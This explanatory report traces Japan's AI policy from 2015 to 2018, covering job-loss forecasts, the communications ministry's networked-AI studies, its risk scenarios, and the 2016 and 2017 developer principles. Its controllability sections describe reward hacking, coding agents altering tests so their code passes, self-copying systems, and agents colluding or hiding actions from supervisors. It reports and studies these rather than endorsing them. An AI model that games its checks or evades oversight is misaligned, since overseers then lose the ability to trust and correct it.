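Inoue used the same example to reach a gloomier conclusion. Inoue's later slides for MIC, *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方*, also break a shop clerk's job into tasks, some of which machines take over. The shop then needs less labour for the same sales and can employ fewer clerks. The clerks keep their jobs if lower costs bring lower prices and customers then buy much more. But people don't eat twice as much rice because it gets cheaper, so jobs that supply necessities are likely to shrink. Inoue argues that economists should ask how many clerks will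 be left, instead of whether the occupation will disappear. The 49 percent and 9 percent figures don't measure how many will be left.

### A country short of workers

In the United States and Europe, people worried mainly that automation would widen inequality. Japanese officials and businesses more often presented it as a remedy for ageing and a shrinking workforce, according to the 2018 parliamentary report in EPTA's catalogue. Forecasters expected the labour force to fall from 67.2 million in 2017 to 58.5 million in 2040, which made machines that could replace the lost workers seem welcome.

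Frey and Osborne made this case themselves in a Japanese newspaper. In *The Great Escape* (2016), they called automation the answer to Japan's long stagnation. Nomura went further and reinterpreted its own estimate, which had been seen as a threat to jobs a few years earlier. In later slides for the labour ministry, it said that automation could do the work of only 49 percent of the workforce, so the country would have to find foreign workers or accept poorer service for the rest.

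METI also used forecasts to suggest that adopting AI faster would protect workers. According to a labour ministry comparison of studies, METI expected Japan to lose 7.35 million jobs if it carried on as it was, but only 1.61 million if it transformed its industries.

The argument's weakness is that labour shortages and surpluses occur in different occupations. Nomura's list of jobs that machines could take includes accounting clerks, bank tellers and local government office staff. Its list of jobs that machines could not take includes care-home workers, whom an ageing country increasingly needs. A 50-year-old accounting clerk can't easily become a care worker, and would probably earn less. Yamamoto raised a related problem at a labour ministry hearing in December 2017. Japanese firms tend to keep their permanent staff, so they had kept a lot of routine work that firms elsewhere had already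 automated. This had protected people so far, but it meant job losses could come suddenly. Yamamoto was especially worried about temporary and part-time workers, because firms had given them the most routine tasks.

It is harder to say how frightened workers themselves were. Arisa Ema and Hiromitsu Hattori, who introduced the English version of the parliamentary report, mention the common claim that Japanese people are more optimistic than others about AI and robots at work. The hopeful answers about products and jobs in the Cabinet Office's 2019 survey fit that claim, though someone can welcome cheaper goods and still fear losing a job. MIC had Nomura survey workers for a March 2016 report on how digital technology would change employment.

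### What reached the ministry

The government was discussing the singularity before most of the public had heard of it. MIC's study group on the acceleration of intelligence in information technology first met on 6 February 2015. A senior official, Sakamoto, opened the meeting by saying that computers were expected to overtake human abilities and that people needed to rethink their relationship with machines. The 12 members included Matsuo and Kawakami, the president of NTT Data, the head of Intel's Japanese arm and an editorial writer from the *Nikkei*. The group met five times and reported in June.

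The group asked whether anyone could build an AI that completely surpassed human intelligence, when this might happen and whether such an AI could reproduce itself. Most members thought that by 2045 machines would beat people at some things but not match them overall, because human intelligence depends on having a body and living among other people. Some objected that researchers might match human intelligence sooner by copying the brain. The Japanese report states that AI that surpasses humans could become a reality over a longer period. The official English abstract, MIC's *Study Group concerning the Vision of the Future Society* (2015), says only that "the view is also discussed".

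After answering the question about the singularity, the group more or less set it aside. The members wrote that it mattered most that machines with advanced powers of judgement and creation were certain to arrive in the near future, whether or not there was ever a singularity. Stephen Hawking's warning that full AI could end the human race appears in a footnote, as does Elon Musk's remark that AI was probably the biggest threat to human existence. But the group did recommend principles for AI research and suggested, among other things, that people should have the final say over what an AI does, an idea that later became the principle of controllability.

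The group could not tell whether AI would create more jobs than it destroyed, or whether the gains or the losses would come first, and it thought governments might eventually have to redistribute wealth. MIC's 2016 white paper quoted an expert who compared AI with the car, which put coachmen out of work but created jobs for drivers and factory workers. The ministry was less sure, and noted that past technologies had affected skills and wages in different ways.

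A second MIC panel, with 37 members, met from February to June 2016. Its members included Inoue, Matsuo and Yamamoto, according to MIC's membership list. The panel's report listed 20 issues for future work, including labour law (number 17) and income redistribution (number 18). It gave basic income, one of the more radical ideas in the public debate, as an example of redistribution, but only as a topic for study. When the labour ministry later summarised the Conference's 2017 report, the remedies it listed for lost jobs were education, training and smooth transitions into new jobs. The Advisory Board's note on machines surpassing people followed in March 2017.

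### The forecasts ten years on

Nomura's period of 10 to 20 years began in 2025, when Japan's jobless rate was about 2.5 percent, among the lowest in any rich country. This counts against reading the 49 percent as a forecast of imminent layoffs, but it doesn't refute the figure, which was an estimate of what machines could do by as late as 2035.

Nomura's estimate of which jobs were safe has held up badly. Its list of occupations that computers could probably not take over includes copywriters, graphic designers, composers and scriptwriters. In recent slides for MIC, Inoue names writers and designers among the people most exposed to generative AI, which produces text and pictures on request. Taxi drivers and office cleaners, whom Nomura listed as probably replaceable, have proved harder to replace than the experts expected.

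Researchers now have better measures of exposure to automation. *The Automation Risk Index (ARI) database for Japan* (Fukao, Ikeuchi and colleagues, 2025) builds on Frey and Osborne's work and rates Japanese occupations by how susceptible they are to automation by AI and robots. An index like this can't show how many people have lost their jobs. Inoue also mentions in the slides that Japanese firms are hiring fewer middle-aged programmers, but gives no figures.

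The unemployment rate may not be the best measure of AI's effect on jobs. In Japan, many workers retire each year and fewer young people replace them, so a company can halve its accounting department without dismissing anyone.

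## The communications ministry's study of networked AI, 2015–2017

MIC's first study group, in 2015, examined everything that was making information technology more intelligent, from faster chips to brain-computer links. The panel that followed in February 2016, led by Osamu Sudoh, who later chaired the Conference, chose a narrower subject. At the first meeting, its members agreed that the central change would be the connection of AI systems to networks and to one another. According to MIC's June 2016 report, they renamed the panel to reflect this.

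### Why a telecommunications ministry took up AI

Rivalry with other ministries gave MIC a motive for talking about networks, but networked AI also raised questions like those MIC already dealt with in telephone and internet services. A program that plays Go on one computer raises few questions for a telecommunications ministry, but when one company's AI system has to work with another's, somebody must decide which data formats they share, whether a company may refuse to connect a rival, and who hears the complaint if it does.

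In MIC's interim report of April 2016, panel members applied the same thinking to AI. They worried that a few cloud companies would collect most of the data, and that a dominant company might later refuse to connect other firms' AI systems to its own, offer them worse terms or buy them up. The panel wanted the government to watch these markets, work towards common technical standards and make it easier for companies to agree on connections.

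The panel also published an estimate by the Mitsubishi Research Institute that AI networking would add 121 trillion yen to Japan's annual output by 2045, compared with a baseline of modest growth. The institute based the estimate on answers from experts in each sector, sometimes as few as five, which gave a range of 44 to 188 trillion yen. The 121 trillion yen figure also included the effects of robots, big data and internet-connected devices. These technologies and AI were the special theme of the ministry's annual white paper that July, according to MIC's *Overview of 2016 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2016).

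The panel defined an AI network system as a communications network with AI among its components. It also studied AI systems that were not yet connected to a network, because most of them could be and probably would be. This broad scope let a ministry responsible for networks study most of AI.

### Four stages of AI networking

The panel adapted its four stages from the 2015 study group.

1. Each AI system works alone. It may use the internet, but it does not coordinate with other AI systems. A law firm's program for searching past cases belongs here.
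2. AI systems form networks and adjust to one another automatically. A self-driving car and sensors on roadside poles, for example, work out the condition of the road and pass it on to the cars behind. Some AI systems manage the work of several specialised ones.
3. AI networks extend human abilities. Sensors sharpen people's senses, robotic devices strengthen their bodies, and computers that decode brain activity connect their minds directly to information.
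4. People and AI networks coexist. The networks surround people like air, and act as a capable butler or even as a friend who shares their joys and troubles.

The argument depends mainly on the step from the first stage to the second. An engineer can test a stand-alone system before releasing it, but a networked system's behaviour also depends on other systems, which may belong to other companies and may change after the test.

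The panel gave the stages no firm dates and expected them to overlap, but it did forecast when particular uses would arrive. It expected sensors and robots to be helping with housework, in ways that fitted each person's routine, by about 2018, though most people still do their own housework. It did not expect AI to hold a natural conversation until about 2030, but chatbots could do so by 2023.

In April 2016 the panel also matched risks to stages. It placed hacking, accidents and invasions of privacy in the first stage, unexpected events when many kinds of AI shared a network in the second, the manipulation of people's minds in the third, and people losing control of a highly autonomous system in the fourth. It revised its view of the fourth risk within two months.

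### The Wisdom Network Society

The panel called its ideal for the fourth stage the Wisdom Network Society, or WINS. In this society, people would live alongside AI networks, create and share knowledge freely and safely, and cooperate across distances in every field.

The name depends on a distinction between intelligence and wisdom. The panel defined intelligence as analysing data, information and knowledge to produce more of them, which a machine can do. It defined wisdom as a person's ability to use intelligence to deal with things. For example, an AI system might compare thousands of patients and suggest two treatments, but a doctor and patient would need wisdom to choose between them. A "network of wisdom" would connect people's abilities of this kind.

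In June the panel explained that it had worded its descriptions of the two stages differently on purpose. The fourth stage, in which "people and AI networks" coexist, merely describes a situation. In the Wisdom Network Society, "people" coexist with AI networks, and people are the subject of the sentence because they are supposed to stay in charge. The wording makes clear what the panel wanted, but it gives no reason to expect people to stay in charge once they depend on the networks for almost everything.

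The panel set out eight ideals for the society, including benefits for everyone, human dignity, fair competition, controllability and transparency, and a democratic say in how AI networks develop. These were aims for society as a whole, and the panel wrote a separate list of eight principles for developers.

The cabinet had adopted Society 5.0 three months before the interim report, so Japan now had two official visions of its future. The panel wrote in a footnote that they did not conflict, because the "super smart society" of Society 5.0 was about connecting things and the Wisdom Network Society was about what people did with knowledge. The Social Principles later used the Cabinet Office's vision, Society 5.0, rather than the panel's.

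The panel also put some of its doubts about its own ideal in footnotes. In one, it raised the possibility that closely connected people would stop pursuing happiness in their own ways and that their ideas of happiness would grow more alike. In another, it recorded the view that an unusually happy society would look as if somebody were controlling it.

### Two subcommittees and twenty scenarios

In October 2016 the Conference took over the panel's work and divided it between two subcommittees. One drafted principles for developers, and the other assessed the impact and risks of AI networking. In an early planning paper for the Conference, MIC listed 16 fields, such as farming, finance and disaster prevention, and proposed to cover six to eight of them in the first year. Progress was slower. Tsuchiya's slides from March 2018 list twelve redrawn fields for the assessment from the users' point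 of view and mark three as done.

The risk subcommittee's proposed method came from the 2016 panel. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of past accidents, but nobody had such records for networks of AI systems. The panel therefore described specific things that might go wrong and considered how to respond. It borrowed a framework from fields such as food safety, in which officials assess a risk, manage it and discuss it with the people affected.

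The panel tried this out on robots because people can easily picture what a robot might do. It chose ten kinds of risk and wrote two scenarios for each. For every scenario it estimated when the risk would appear, how likely it was and how much damage it would do, and listed further risks that might follow. The ratings were rough judgements such as "low" or "large", with "uncertain" as an option. MIC's summary of the June report includes these five:

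| Scenario | Stage | Probability | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver cannot take over when a self-driving car fails | 1 | Medium | Medium |
| Unplanned connections make a robot behave unexpectedly | 2 | Low | Large |
| Several AI systems run one robot, and nobody can trace its reasons | 2 | Medium | Large |
| Self-driving cars share wrong information and paralyse traffic | 2 | Low | Large |
| Abandoned robots band together and demand the vote | 4 | Low | Large |

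The scenario about unplanned connections comes closest to the panel's central idea. Because parts of a network can combine flexibly to do new jobs, they may also combine in ways that no designer expected and make a robot at the other end behave strangely. The panel gave no concrete case, but a hypothetical one could involve two systems that both work as their makers intended. An electricity company's AI turns down the heating in a house to save power, and a care robot detects the cold, infers that a window is open and leaves its patient to look for it.

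The panel thought that such an event could lead to accidents, security failures and loss of control. It recommended studying how each connection affects the robot, finding the cause of any incident and, if necessary, repeating the tests of how the parts work together. This is sensible, but the danger here comes from combinations that nobody has thought of, and tests don't cover those.

In the driver scenario, a car drives itself, but a person must take over in an emergency. Drivers who rarely steer get worse at it, so when the system fails, they can't use the steering wheel and brake well enough to prevent a crash. The panel recognized that people can lose the ability to control a system even if it is designed to be controllable, and it proposed tests and courses to keep drivers in practice.

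The scenario of abandoned robots is less credible. The panel itself doubted whether robots could become intelligent enough to demand rights, or would want to. It suggested registering robots and restricting the development of AI that might rebel against people.

Before the exercise, the panel had expected loss of control in the fourth stage. The driver scenario and another about hijacked robot software showed that it could happen on a small scale in the first. The panel also concluded that a failure in one machine could spread through the network to others, so precautions had to cover the whole network. Society 5.0 had left out both problems.

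### The eight principles of 2016

The panel modelled its principles for developers on guidelines from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, whose privacy guidelines of 1980 also consist of eight principles. The official English version is MIC's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*. In brief, developers of networked AI should observe these principles:

- Transparency: ensure that people can explain and verify what the system does.
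- User assistance: consider how the system can help users and give them suitable choices.
- Controllability: ensure that people can control the system.
- Security: ensure that the system is robust and dependable.
- Safety: take care that the system does not endanger the lives or bodies of users or other people.
- Privacy: take care that the system does not infringe the privacy of users or other people.
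- Ethics: respect human dignity and individual autonomy in research and development.
- Accountability: answer to users and others with a stake in the system.

Developers must "ensure" controllability but need only give "consideration" to safety, perhaps because nobody can guarantee that a machine will never hurt anyone. The nine principles of 2017 later weakened the controllability requirement.

The panel's notes on controllability were much more detailed than the one-line principle. They listed three things that could make a system misbehave: the mixture of AI systems on a network, changes made by users or outsiders, and changes a system made to itself. They also described two kinds of control, drawn from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The first limits what a system can do, for example by restricting its access to networks or giving it an emergency stop. The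 second shapes what it tries to do, through rules, goals or the reward function, which is the score a learning system tries to raise.

Other notes were about networks. The panel wanted developers to consider how to divide control within a network, and in June it added the problem of an AI system that loses its connection to whatever controls it. The panel raised these as topics for study and didn't propose solutions. Its members also wanted to protect innovation, and one compared the task to balancing a car's accelerator, steering wheel and brake.

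Sanae Takaichi, the communications minister, took the principles to the G7 meeting in Takamatsu two weeks after the panel published them. The other governments agreed to further discussion but did not commit to the principles. In June the cabinet's growth strategy also called for international principles for AI developers, giving transparency and controllability as examples.

The Conference still had to decide what form the guidelines should take. Its planning paper compared a single set for all uses of AI, a separate set for each field, and a combination of the two. MIC officials warned that separate sets might contradict one another, since AI networks would span different fields. For instance, if a hospital's AI system orders medicine from a delivery company's drones, it is unclear whether the rules for health care or for transport should come first.

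### The network idea ten years later

By 2026 people were using AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers, in teams that divide up the work and exchange messages. The panel's second stage describes this fairly well. The panel foresaw that some systems would manage others, that systems working together could behave in ways that tests of each one would not reveal, and that the cause of a failure could be hard to trace. Researchers who study interacting agents now work on all of these problems.

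The panel was less successful in predicting what kind of AI would make up the networks. It expected a wide variety of specialised systems, and one member argued that a network of them would be more efficient than a single "monster AI". Developers have since built general-purpose models that can write, program and give advice, and a team of agents may consist of many copies of one model. Copies are likely to share weaknesses, so an agent checking another's work may miss a mistake it would have made itself. Only a few of the panel's twenty scenarios involve interacting AI systems, and none involves copies of one model with a shared weakness.

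The scenarios also treat harmful combinations of AI systems as accidents or the work of criminals, except for the robots that demand the vote. Researchers now ask whether agents might collude, for example by keeping prices high or hiding their actions from the people who supervise them. Robots were a poor model for this kind of risk, because an agent can do a lot of damage with an email account and permission to change software, and a registration scheme for robots would not cover such an agent.

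The panel recommended disconnecting an out-of-control robot from the network, stopping it and repairing it, but noted that nothing might be able to do the robot's work in the meantime. This problem grows as people rely more on the network. A family can manage without a cleaning robot for a week, but a hospital that uses connected machines to cover its night shifts may not be able to switch them off.

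## The 2017 draft guidelines for AI developers

The Conference spent nine months turning the eight principles of 2016 into a text that Japan could present internationally. The subcommittee under Susumu Hirano did most of the drafting. MIC asked for public comments twice, first on a list of open questions over the New Year of 2017 and then on a full draft in June and July. Between the rounds, it held an international symposium in Tokyo, according to its call for comments. The Conference published the R&D Guidelines on 28 July.

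The full title calls them a draft "for International Discussions" because they were intended as a proposal for other governments. According to MIC's minutes, Hori, the subcommittee's technical adviser, said in February 2017 that commenters seemed to have mistaken the draft for a binding rule that would apply in Japan. Itakura, another member, thought the mistake was natural because people expect a ministry to write rules for its own country.

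### Which systems and which developers

MIC at first planned to leave AI undefined because researchers had never agreed on a definition. Commenters objected that software developers might hold back if they could not tell whether the guidelines applied to them. The drafters then defined AI software as software that can change its own outputs or program during use by learning from data, information or knowledge. They defined an AI system as any system that contains such software, such as a robot or a cloud service. A spam filter that learns from the messages people delete therefore counts as AI, but even a complicated payroll program does not. Read strictly, the definition also excludes a program that stopped learning before release.

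The draft guidelines define a developer as anyone who does research and development on AI systems, including a company that runs an online service on a system it built. A company that builds another firm's AI into its own product is a user in relation to that firm. Some commenters wanted to exempt researchers, but MIC replied that research and development were now too closely linked to separate. MIC did exempt work in closed spaces, out of respect for academic freedom. After commenters pointed out that many laboratories work in the cloud, it added secure "sandboxes" (sealed-off computing environments) to the examples of a closed space. The duties start when a developer connects a system to a network, so the exemption covers work in a sandbox only while the sandbox stays sealed off.

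The subcommittee also considered exempting developers who never supply their systems to anyone else. Hori argued against this because such systems might still end up on a network. Ohya, the deputy head of the subcommittee on impact and risk, relayed an argument that guidelines would give researchers more freedom. Universities were likely to start sending AI projects to ethics boards, as they already did in medicine. A board with no standard to apply tends to refuse anything that might cause trouble, so researchers would have a better chance of approval if they could point to internationally shared guidelines. Most of the subcommittee chose to include these developers, and Hori reported that the researchers agreed, according to MIC's minutes of June 2017.

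### Five philosophies and nine principles

The guidelines start from five "basic philosophies", which James Wright sets out in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*:

1. People should live in harmony with AI networks, in a human-centred society that respects human dignity and individual autonomy.
2. Countries and stakeholders should share the guidelines as non-binding soft law, along with examples of good practice.
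3. There should be a proper balance between the benefits and the risks of AI networks.
4. The guidelines should favour no particular technology and should not burden developers too heavily.
5. Stakeholders should review the guidelines regularly and revise them flexibly.

Only the first item in the guidelines' philosophy describes a kind of society. The others mostly concern how to handle the guidelines, and they reassure developers more than they instruct them. Two subcommittee members wanted a fixed date for the review, and one suggested five years, but the published philosophy only calls for regular review.

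The nine principles follow. The wording of the duties below comes from Tsuchiya's summary.

| Principle | What developers should do | Change from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Pay attention to whether AI systems can connect and work with one another | New |
| Transparency | Pay attention to whether people can verify inputs and outputs and explain the system's judgements | "Ensure" became "pay attention" |
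| Controllability | Pay attention to the controllability of AI systems | "Ensure" became "pay attention" |
| Safety | Take into consideration that systems will not harm the life, body or property of users or others | Property added |
| Security | Pay attention to the security of AI systems | "Ensure" became "pay attention" |
| Privacy | Take into consideration that systems will not infringe the privacy of users or others | Little change |
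| Ethics | Respect human dignity and individual autonomy | Little change |
| User assistance | Take into consideration that systems will support users and give them suitable choices | Little change |
| Accountability | Make efforts to be accountable to users and other stakeholders | Now a duty to "make efforts" |

The principle of collaboration is meant to promote the benefits of AI, and it comes directly from MIC's work on networks. Hayashi, a member of the subcommittee, asked the drafters to distinguish between a company's refusal to connect and technical incompatibility between systems.

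By February 2017 the drafters had softened the explanation as well as the verbs, adding that developers should follow the principles as far as possible, given the technology they use. Kurosaka, a member who worried about the burden on developers, called this addition very important. Kurihara, another member, agreed that it made the text easier to accept but pointed out that nobody could say what "as far as possible" required. Kurihara therefore wanted to continue the discussion until people agreed on an answer.

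Takahashi told the subcommittee that a system making decisions about people's lives needs far more transparency than a program that draws pictures. During the first consultation, a commenter asked whether deep learning would be transparent enough if its developers knew what data they had put in and how they had trained the program. MIC answered that it would, as long as the developers could verify the inputs and outputs, explain the system's judgements and account for them to users. This is hard, because the developers of a deep-learning system often can't explain why it reached a particular judgement.

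Judging by MIC's replies to the second consultation, the explanations of the other principles were fairly concrete. Privacy covers an undisturbed private life, personal data and the secrecy of communications. User assistance includes clear controls, design that suits vulnerable people, and "nudges" that offer users a choice at the right moment. According to Shimpo, a member, accountability means answering for how one has handled the other eight principles.

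In the second consultation, a commenter asked for bans to ensure that AI would remain a tool, never carry arms and never copy itself. MIC did not adopt them and pointed instead to the explanation of the ethics principle, under which developers should bear international human rights and humanitarian law in mind and take care that AI does not unduly damage human values. MIC said the debate on autonomous weapons had prompted this passage. According to MIC's minutes, members had disagreed in April about how much to say on the subject. Terada wanted more about military use and misuse. Katsuki replied that the harm lay in such uses, and that people should remain free to develop and run programs.

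### What controllability asked of developers

Another commenter thought the principle of controllability should be called the principle of risk assessment. MIC disagreed, explaining that developers should also manage the risks to controllability after assessing them. This includes supervision, in which people or other trustworthy AI systems monitor the system and give warnings. It also includes acting when something goes wrong, for example by stopping the system, disconnecting it from the network or repairing it.

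According to the same reply, a footnote in the guidelines lists two risks to look for. The first is reward hacking, in which a system formally achieves its goal by doing something its developers never wanted. For example, a phone company's customer-service program that is scored on how few complaints come in could raise its score by making the complaint form hard to find instead of helping customers. The second is that a system learns in use and begins to behave in ways its developers did not intend. The same program might become rude after learning from angry callers. MIC added that the drafters also had in mind systems that copy themselves and so become impossible to control.

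Before releasing the customer-service program, the developer should work out how it could reduce complaints without helping anybody. After release, a manager or a monitoring program could compare the number of complaints with the number of customers who leave. If both the score and the departures go up, the company can stop the program, disconnect it from the website and change how it scores success.

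These steps are sensible. Reward hacking has become a common problem with AI agents that write software, some of which alter tests so that their code passes. The weak point is the trustworthy AI supervisor, because MIC did not explain how a developer could tell that one AI system was fit to supervise another.

The most serious objection came from a commenter in the first consultation, who wrote that the controllability principle was unrealistic because nobody could be sure of stopping an AI system safely. The commenter thought it would be better to work out which risks society could accept. MIC replied that the principles did not set a standard for developers to meet. It said developers should attend to controllability as far as their technology allows, then account for what they have done, including the limits of their control. A company could therefore follow the guidelines and still release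 a system that it could not reliably stop, provided it admitted this. This is a weak requirement, but an honest admission would at least give customers and officials something to act on, unlike a promise that engineers could not keep.

### Scientists who doubted control and lawyers who demanded it

The experts who wrote the text were divided on the same point. One of Wright's interviewees recalled in 2021 that consensus had been hard to reach. Computer scientists in the group argued that people would not be able to control AI in the future, while legal scholars said that people must control it. The group settled on abstract soft law that both sides could accept. "We refrained from writing principles in a manner like legal code or hard law," the interviewee told Wright.

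The scientists and the lawyers could both be right, because the scientists were predicting what people would be able to do and the lawyers were saying what society should insist on. If they were, developers should not build systems that nobody can control. The group could avoid this conclusion by asking developers only to pay attention to controllability, which both a scientist who expected control to fail and a lawyer who thought it essential could accept.

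This account rests on one person's memory about four years later, and Wright gives it in a passage about both the R&D Guidelines and the later Utilization Guidelines. MIC's minutes partly support it. In April 2017 Kurihara urged the subcommittee to consider AI that moves about beyond human control or builds itself, while granting that this was not yet the main issue. But in the meetings from February to July, members spent much more time on the burden for companies and researchers. Pressure from industry probably did at least as much to soften the wording.

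### Industry's objections

The Japan Association of New Economy (JANE), a business group with many internet companies among its members, sent MIC its views on 31 January 2017. It wrote that innovation in AI needed a free and open environment. It wanted MIC to explain how AI differed from ordinary computing, and to deal with privacy when people use a system rather than while developers are building it. It also warned that developers could be discouraged by requests for information and third-party certification of their systems. JANE also asked the government to consider the economic and social inequalities that AI might cause.

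MIC added a definition of AI but kept the privacy principle. It had also suggested that an impartial expert body might assess whether AI systems followed the principles, using information that developers volunteered. Commenters said that such certification would discourage development. Although the proposal was voluntary, MIC deleted it so that nobody would think the government planned to make certification compulsory. Without it, outsiders had much less chance of finding out whether a company that claimed to follow the principles did. MIC hoped instead that standards bodies would publish model ways of following the principles.

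Company representatives on the subcommittee continued to raise objections in February. Kuse of IBM Japan said that the draft had become looser but still seemed too strict, and asked for a more positive statement of purpose. Sugihara of Google, who had joined in December, feared conservative or arbitrary principles and preferred to share good examples and rely on people's good faith. Hori answered that if Japan had no AI governance at all, its companies might be unable to do business in America or Europe. Hirano thought that guidelines could calm public fears, which would otherwise keep AI development and adoption from getting far.

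The drafters usually answered that the guidelines were not binding. Wright notes that they even capitalised "NOT" when they wrote that it was inappropriate to treat the guidelines as a step towards regulation. They gave researchers a similar answer. For example, a scientist who needed to withhold part of an experiment from a volunteer could still satisfy the accountability principle if the volunteer agreed to this after a proper explanation.

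This answer did not satisfy IBM. Its representative, Yamamoto, said in July that a company that meant to follow the guidelines would lose some freedom in its research, even if they were not legally binding. Yamamoto had a point, since voluntary guidelines are useless unless they change behaviour. The drafters could not promise both that the text would influence developers and that it would place no burden on them. Jitsuzumi, an academic member, had said in February that people would need some incentive to follow non-binding rules.

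### The last argument, over AGI

The longest dispute was over whether the guidelines should cover AGI. Hirano told the Conference in June that most of the subcommittee wanted to include it. Influential groups abroad also covered it, including the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, and the engineers' association IEEE, and a Japanese proposal had to be able to join that discussion. Members opposed including "strong AI", by which they meant AI with a consciousness of its own. Nakagawa, a computing professor, added that such a system might set its own goals and try to survive and multiply, but did not expect one soon and advised the group to leave the term out.

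In the second consultation, commenters objected that AGI was far off and that including it might restrict research. MIC replied that the guidelines were mainly about the specialised AI already in use, but that the definition "may include" AGI. It added that experts disagreed about when AGI would arrive, and that many saw specialised and general AI as points on a continuous scale. General-purpose language models have since borne out the idea of a continuous scale, since no clear line separates them from earlier specialised systems.

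The subcommittees met jointly on 20 July, eight days before publication. Yamamoto said that "may include" meant almost the same as "include", and that IBM could not agree to it. According to MIC's minutes, the replies included these:

- Ohya argued that if AGI was as distant as IBM believed, including it could not hinder anyone now, and the Conference could change the text later if it did. An AGI would also be harder to predict than a system with one purpose, and so probably more dangerous. The prudent course was to include it until someone showed that it was safe.
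- Itakura warned that company lawyers and university ethics committees with no guidance might be harsher on AGI than the guidelines were. If AGI fell outside the text, developers could also escape the principles simply by calling their product AGI.
- Kondo, who spoke from the users' point of view, called the principles common sense and said that developers who refused to accept them would make users uneasy.

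Ohya's argument is the strongest of these, because it holds whether AGI is near or far. Yamamoto's best reply was that nobody could write useful guidance for a system whose form and risks were unknown. That would be a reason to avoid detailed rules, but not a general duty to pay attention to controllability.

Google's representative suggested, as a compromise, mentioning AGI only as a matter for future study. Arisa Ema proposed keeping AGI in the definition but treating it separately, as some foreign groups did. When the full Conference met on 25 July, IBM had changed its position slightly. Onodera, speaking for the company, said that it did not want to exempt AGI from the principles. It wanted the guidelines to refer simply to "AI" and the accompanying report to record the different opinions. Hirano and Hori resisted, and Hori said that a retreat at this stage would make a bad impression.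 MIC's minutes record no vote. Sudoh, the chair, said that he, the heads of the two subcommittees and others would settle the final wording. The Conference published its report three days later.

What "AI" covered was still unsettled in May 2018, when the Tokyo company Preferred Networks told the Cabinet Office's council on the Social Principles that the council had to specify each time which systems it meant, because a discussion of AGI would be very different from one about existing technology.

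### From Takamatsu to the OECD and the G20

According to MIC, Takaichi had proposed at Takamatsu that discussion of the eight principles continue at the OECD and similar bodies. In December 2016, Hirano reported to the subcommittee on an OECD forum about future technology, according to MIC's minutes. The draft was finished in time for the next meeting of G7 ministers, in Turin in September 2017.

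An annex to the ministers' declaration, quoted by Tsuchiya, cites the "A.I. R&D Guidelines" as an example of national and international events that had helped people exchange views. The ministers recognised a need for more discussion and did not endorse any of the nine principles. They declared a shared vision of "human-centric A.I.", a phrase that any government could accept. In October the OECD and MIC held a conference on AI policy in Paris.

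The OECD adopted its own AI principles in May 2019, and the G20 endorsed a set based on them in June. According to Wright, more than 50 governments have agreed to the G20 version, including the United States and China.

Many people in Japan believe that the Japanese documents shaped the OECD's, but none of the evidence below comes from the OECD or from another country's negotiators. All three of Wright's interviewees said that the documents had this influence, but all three had sat on the committees they were describing. Yoshinaga (2025), in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, writes that the OECD principles reflected the eight principles of 2016, but cites the Conference's own Utilization Guidelines, in which the Conference credits Japan with leading the discussion. A timeline that MIC presented in 2023 lists the 2017 draft, the OECD principles and the G20 principles one after another,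 but that order doesn't prove influence.

The content of the principles doesn't settle the matter either. The OECD and Japanese lists both cover transparency, security, safety and accountability, but so did many others by 2019. Collaboration and controllability, the two Japanese principles that would be easiest to trace, are not among the OECD's five. The two lists may also be similar because they drew on the same sources. One of Wright's interviewees said that the Japanese drafters had combined existing principles from bodies such as the IEEE and the Future of Life Institute, which OECD negotiators could also read. That can't fully explain the Japanese list, because MIC published its eight principles nine months before the Future of Life Institute published its Asilomar principles in January 2017, but it may well be true of the later wording.

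Japan's role in starting the discussion is much easier to establish than its influence on the OECD's text. Japan raised the subject with the G7 three years before the OECD adopted its AI principles, later presented a full draft, and helped hold the Paris conference. It probably helped put AI principles on the OECD's agenda. Showing that it also shaped the text would require finding wording from Japan's draft in the OECD's drafts, or a negotiator from another country who remembered borrowing it.

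## The Cabinet Office advisory report of March 2017

The Cabinet Office's Advisory Board wrote its report while MIC's subcommittee was arguing over how much to ask of developers, and released it on 24 March 2017. The report placed no duties on anyone. The board's members wanted to list the questions that AI raised for society, and they left most of the answers to others. The report includes a short essay on whether AI will surpass humans, a subject close to the one that divided MIC's experts four months later.

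### Twelve members and 150 museum visitors

Yuko Harayama chaired the Advisory Board, which worked under the minister for science and technology policy. The Cabinet Office lists 12 members. They included Yutaka Matsuo and Noriko Arai, who held nearly opposite views on how far machine intelligence could advance, as well as Arisa Ema, two economists, two law professors, a practising lawyer and a professor of education. Toru Nishikawa of Preferred Networks was the only company executive, whereas MIC's Conference had several. Eight ministries and government offices sent observers.

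The Advisory Board met six times between May 2016 and January 2017. In July 2016 the Cabinet Office put a questionnaire on its website, which drew 110 responses. From November the national science museum in Tokyo, Miraikan, ran small workshops for visitors. Museum staff asked them to imagine life in ten years with self-driving cars, medical AI, AI novelists and machines that hold conversations, and to write down what they thought.

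By the last meeting the museum had held 33 sessions and collected 270 comments from 150 people, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. Hopes and worries were about equally common. One visitor thought it would be sad to visit home and be met by a self-driving car instead of a parent. Another worried that novels written for each individual reader would leave people with nothing in common to talk about. Comments from a small group of volunteers can't show what the Japanese public thought, but they raised worries that a panel of professors might have missed.

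### How the case matrix worked

The members started from cases because they wanted to discuss realistic problems. They chose four fields that were familiar to the public or in which Japanese industry was strong: mobility, manufacturing, personal services (including medicine and finance), and conversation. For each field they described technologies that might soon be in use and asked six kinds of question about them. The ethical, legal and social questions came from the ELSI tradition. The Advisory Board added economic questions because of AI's effect on industry and jobs, educational questions because of its effect on children, and questions for researchers.

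The secretariat put the results in a table and looked along each row for problems that came up in more than one field. Liability came up in all four fields, because somebody has to answer for a self-driving car that crashes, a factory robot that injures a worker, a wrong diagnosis or a mistranslation that costs a customer money. It became one of the common issues in the final report.

The Cabinet Office's case studies expand on the table. In one, a driver in their sixties is travelling through a town in a self-driving car when a teenage boy runs out from behind a pole. It is too late to stop, so the car can either brake and hit the boy or swerve into the pole and injure the driver.

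The ethical question is what the designers should have made the self-driving car do, and whether the government, the developer or the person in charge of the car should decide. The report pointed out that people asked to choose between harming one driver and harming three pedestrians usually spare the pedestrians, but tend to change their minds when they imagine buying the car themselves.

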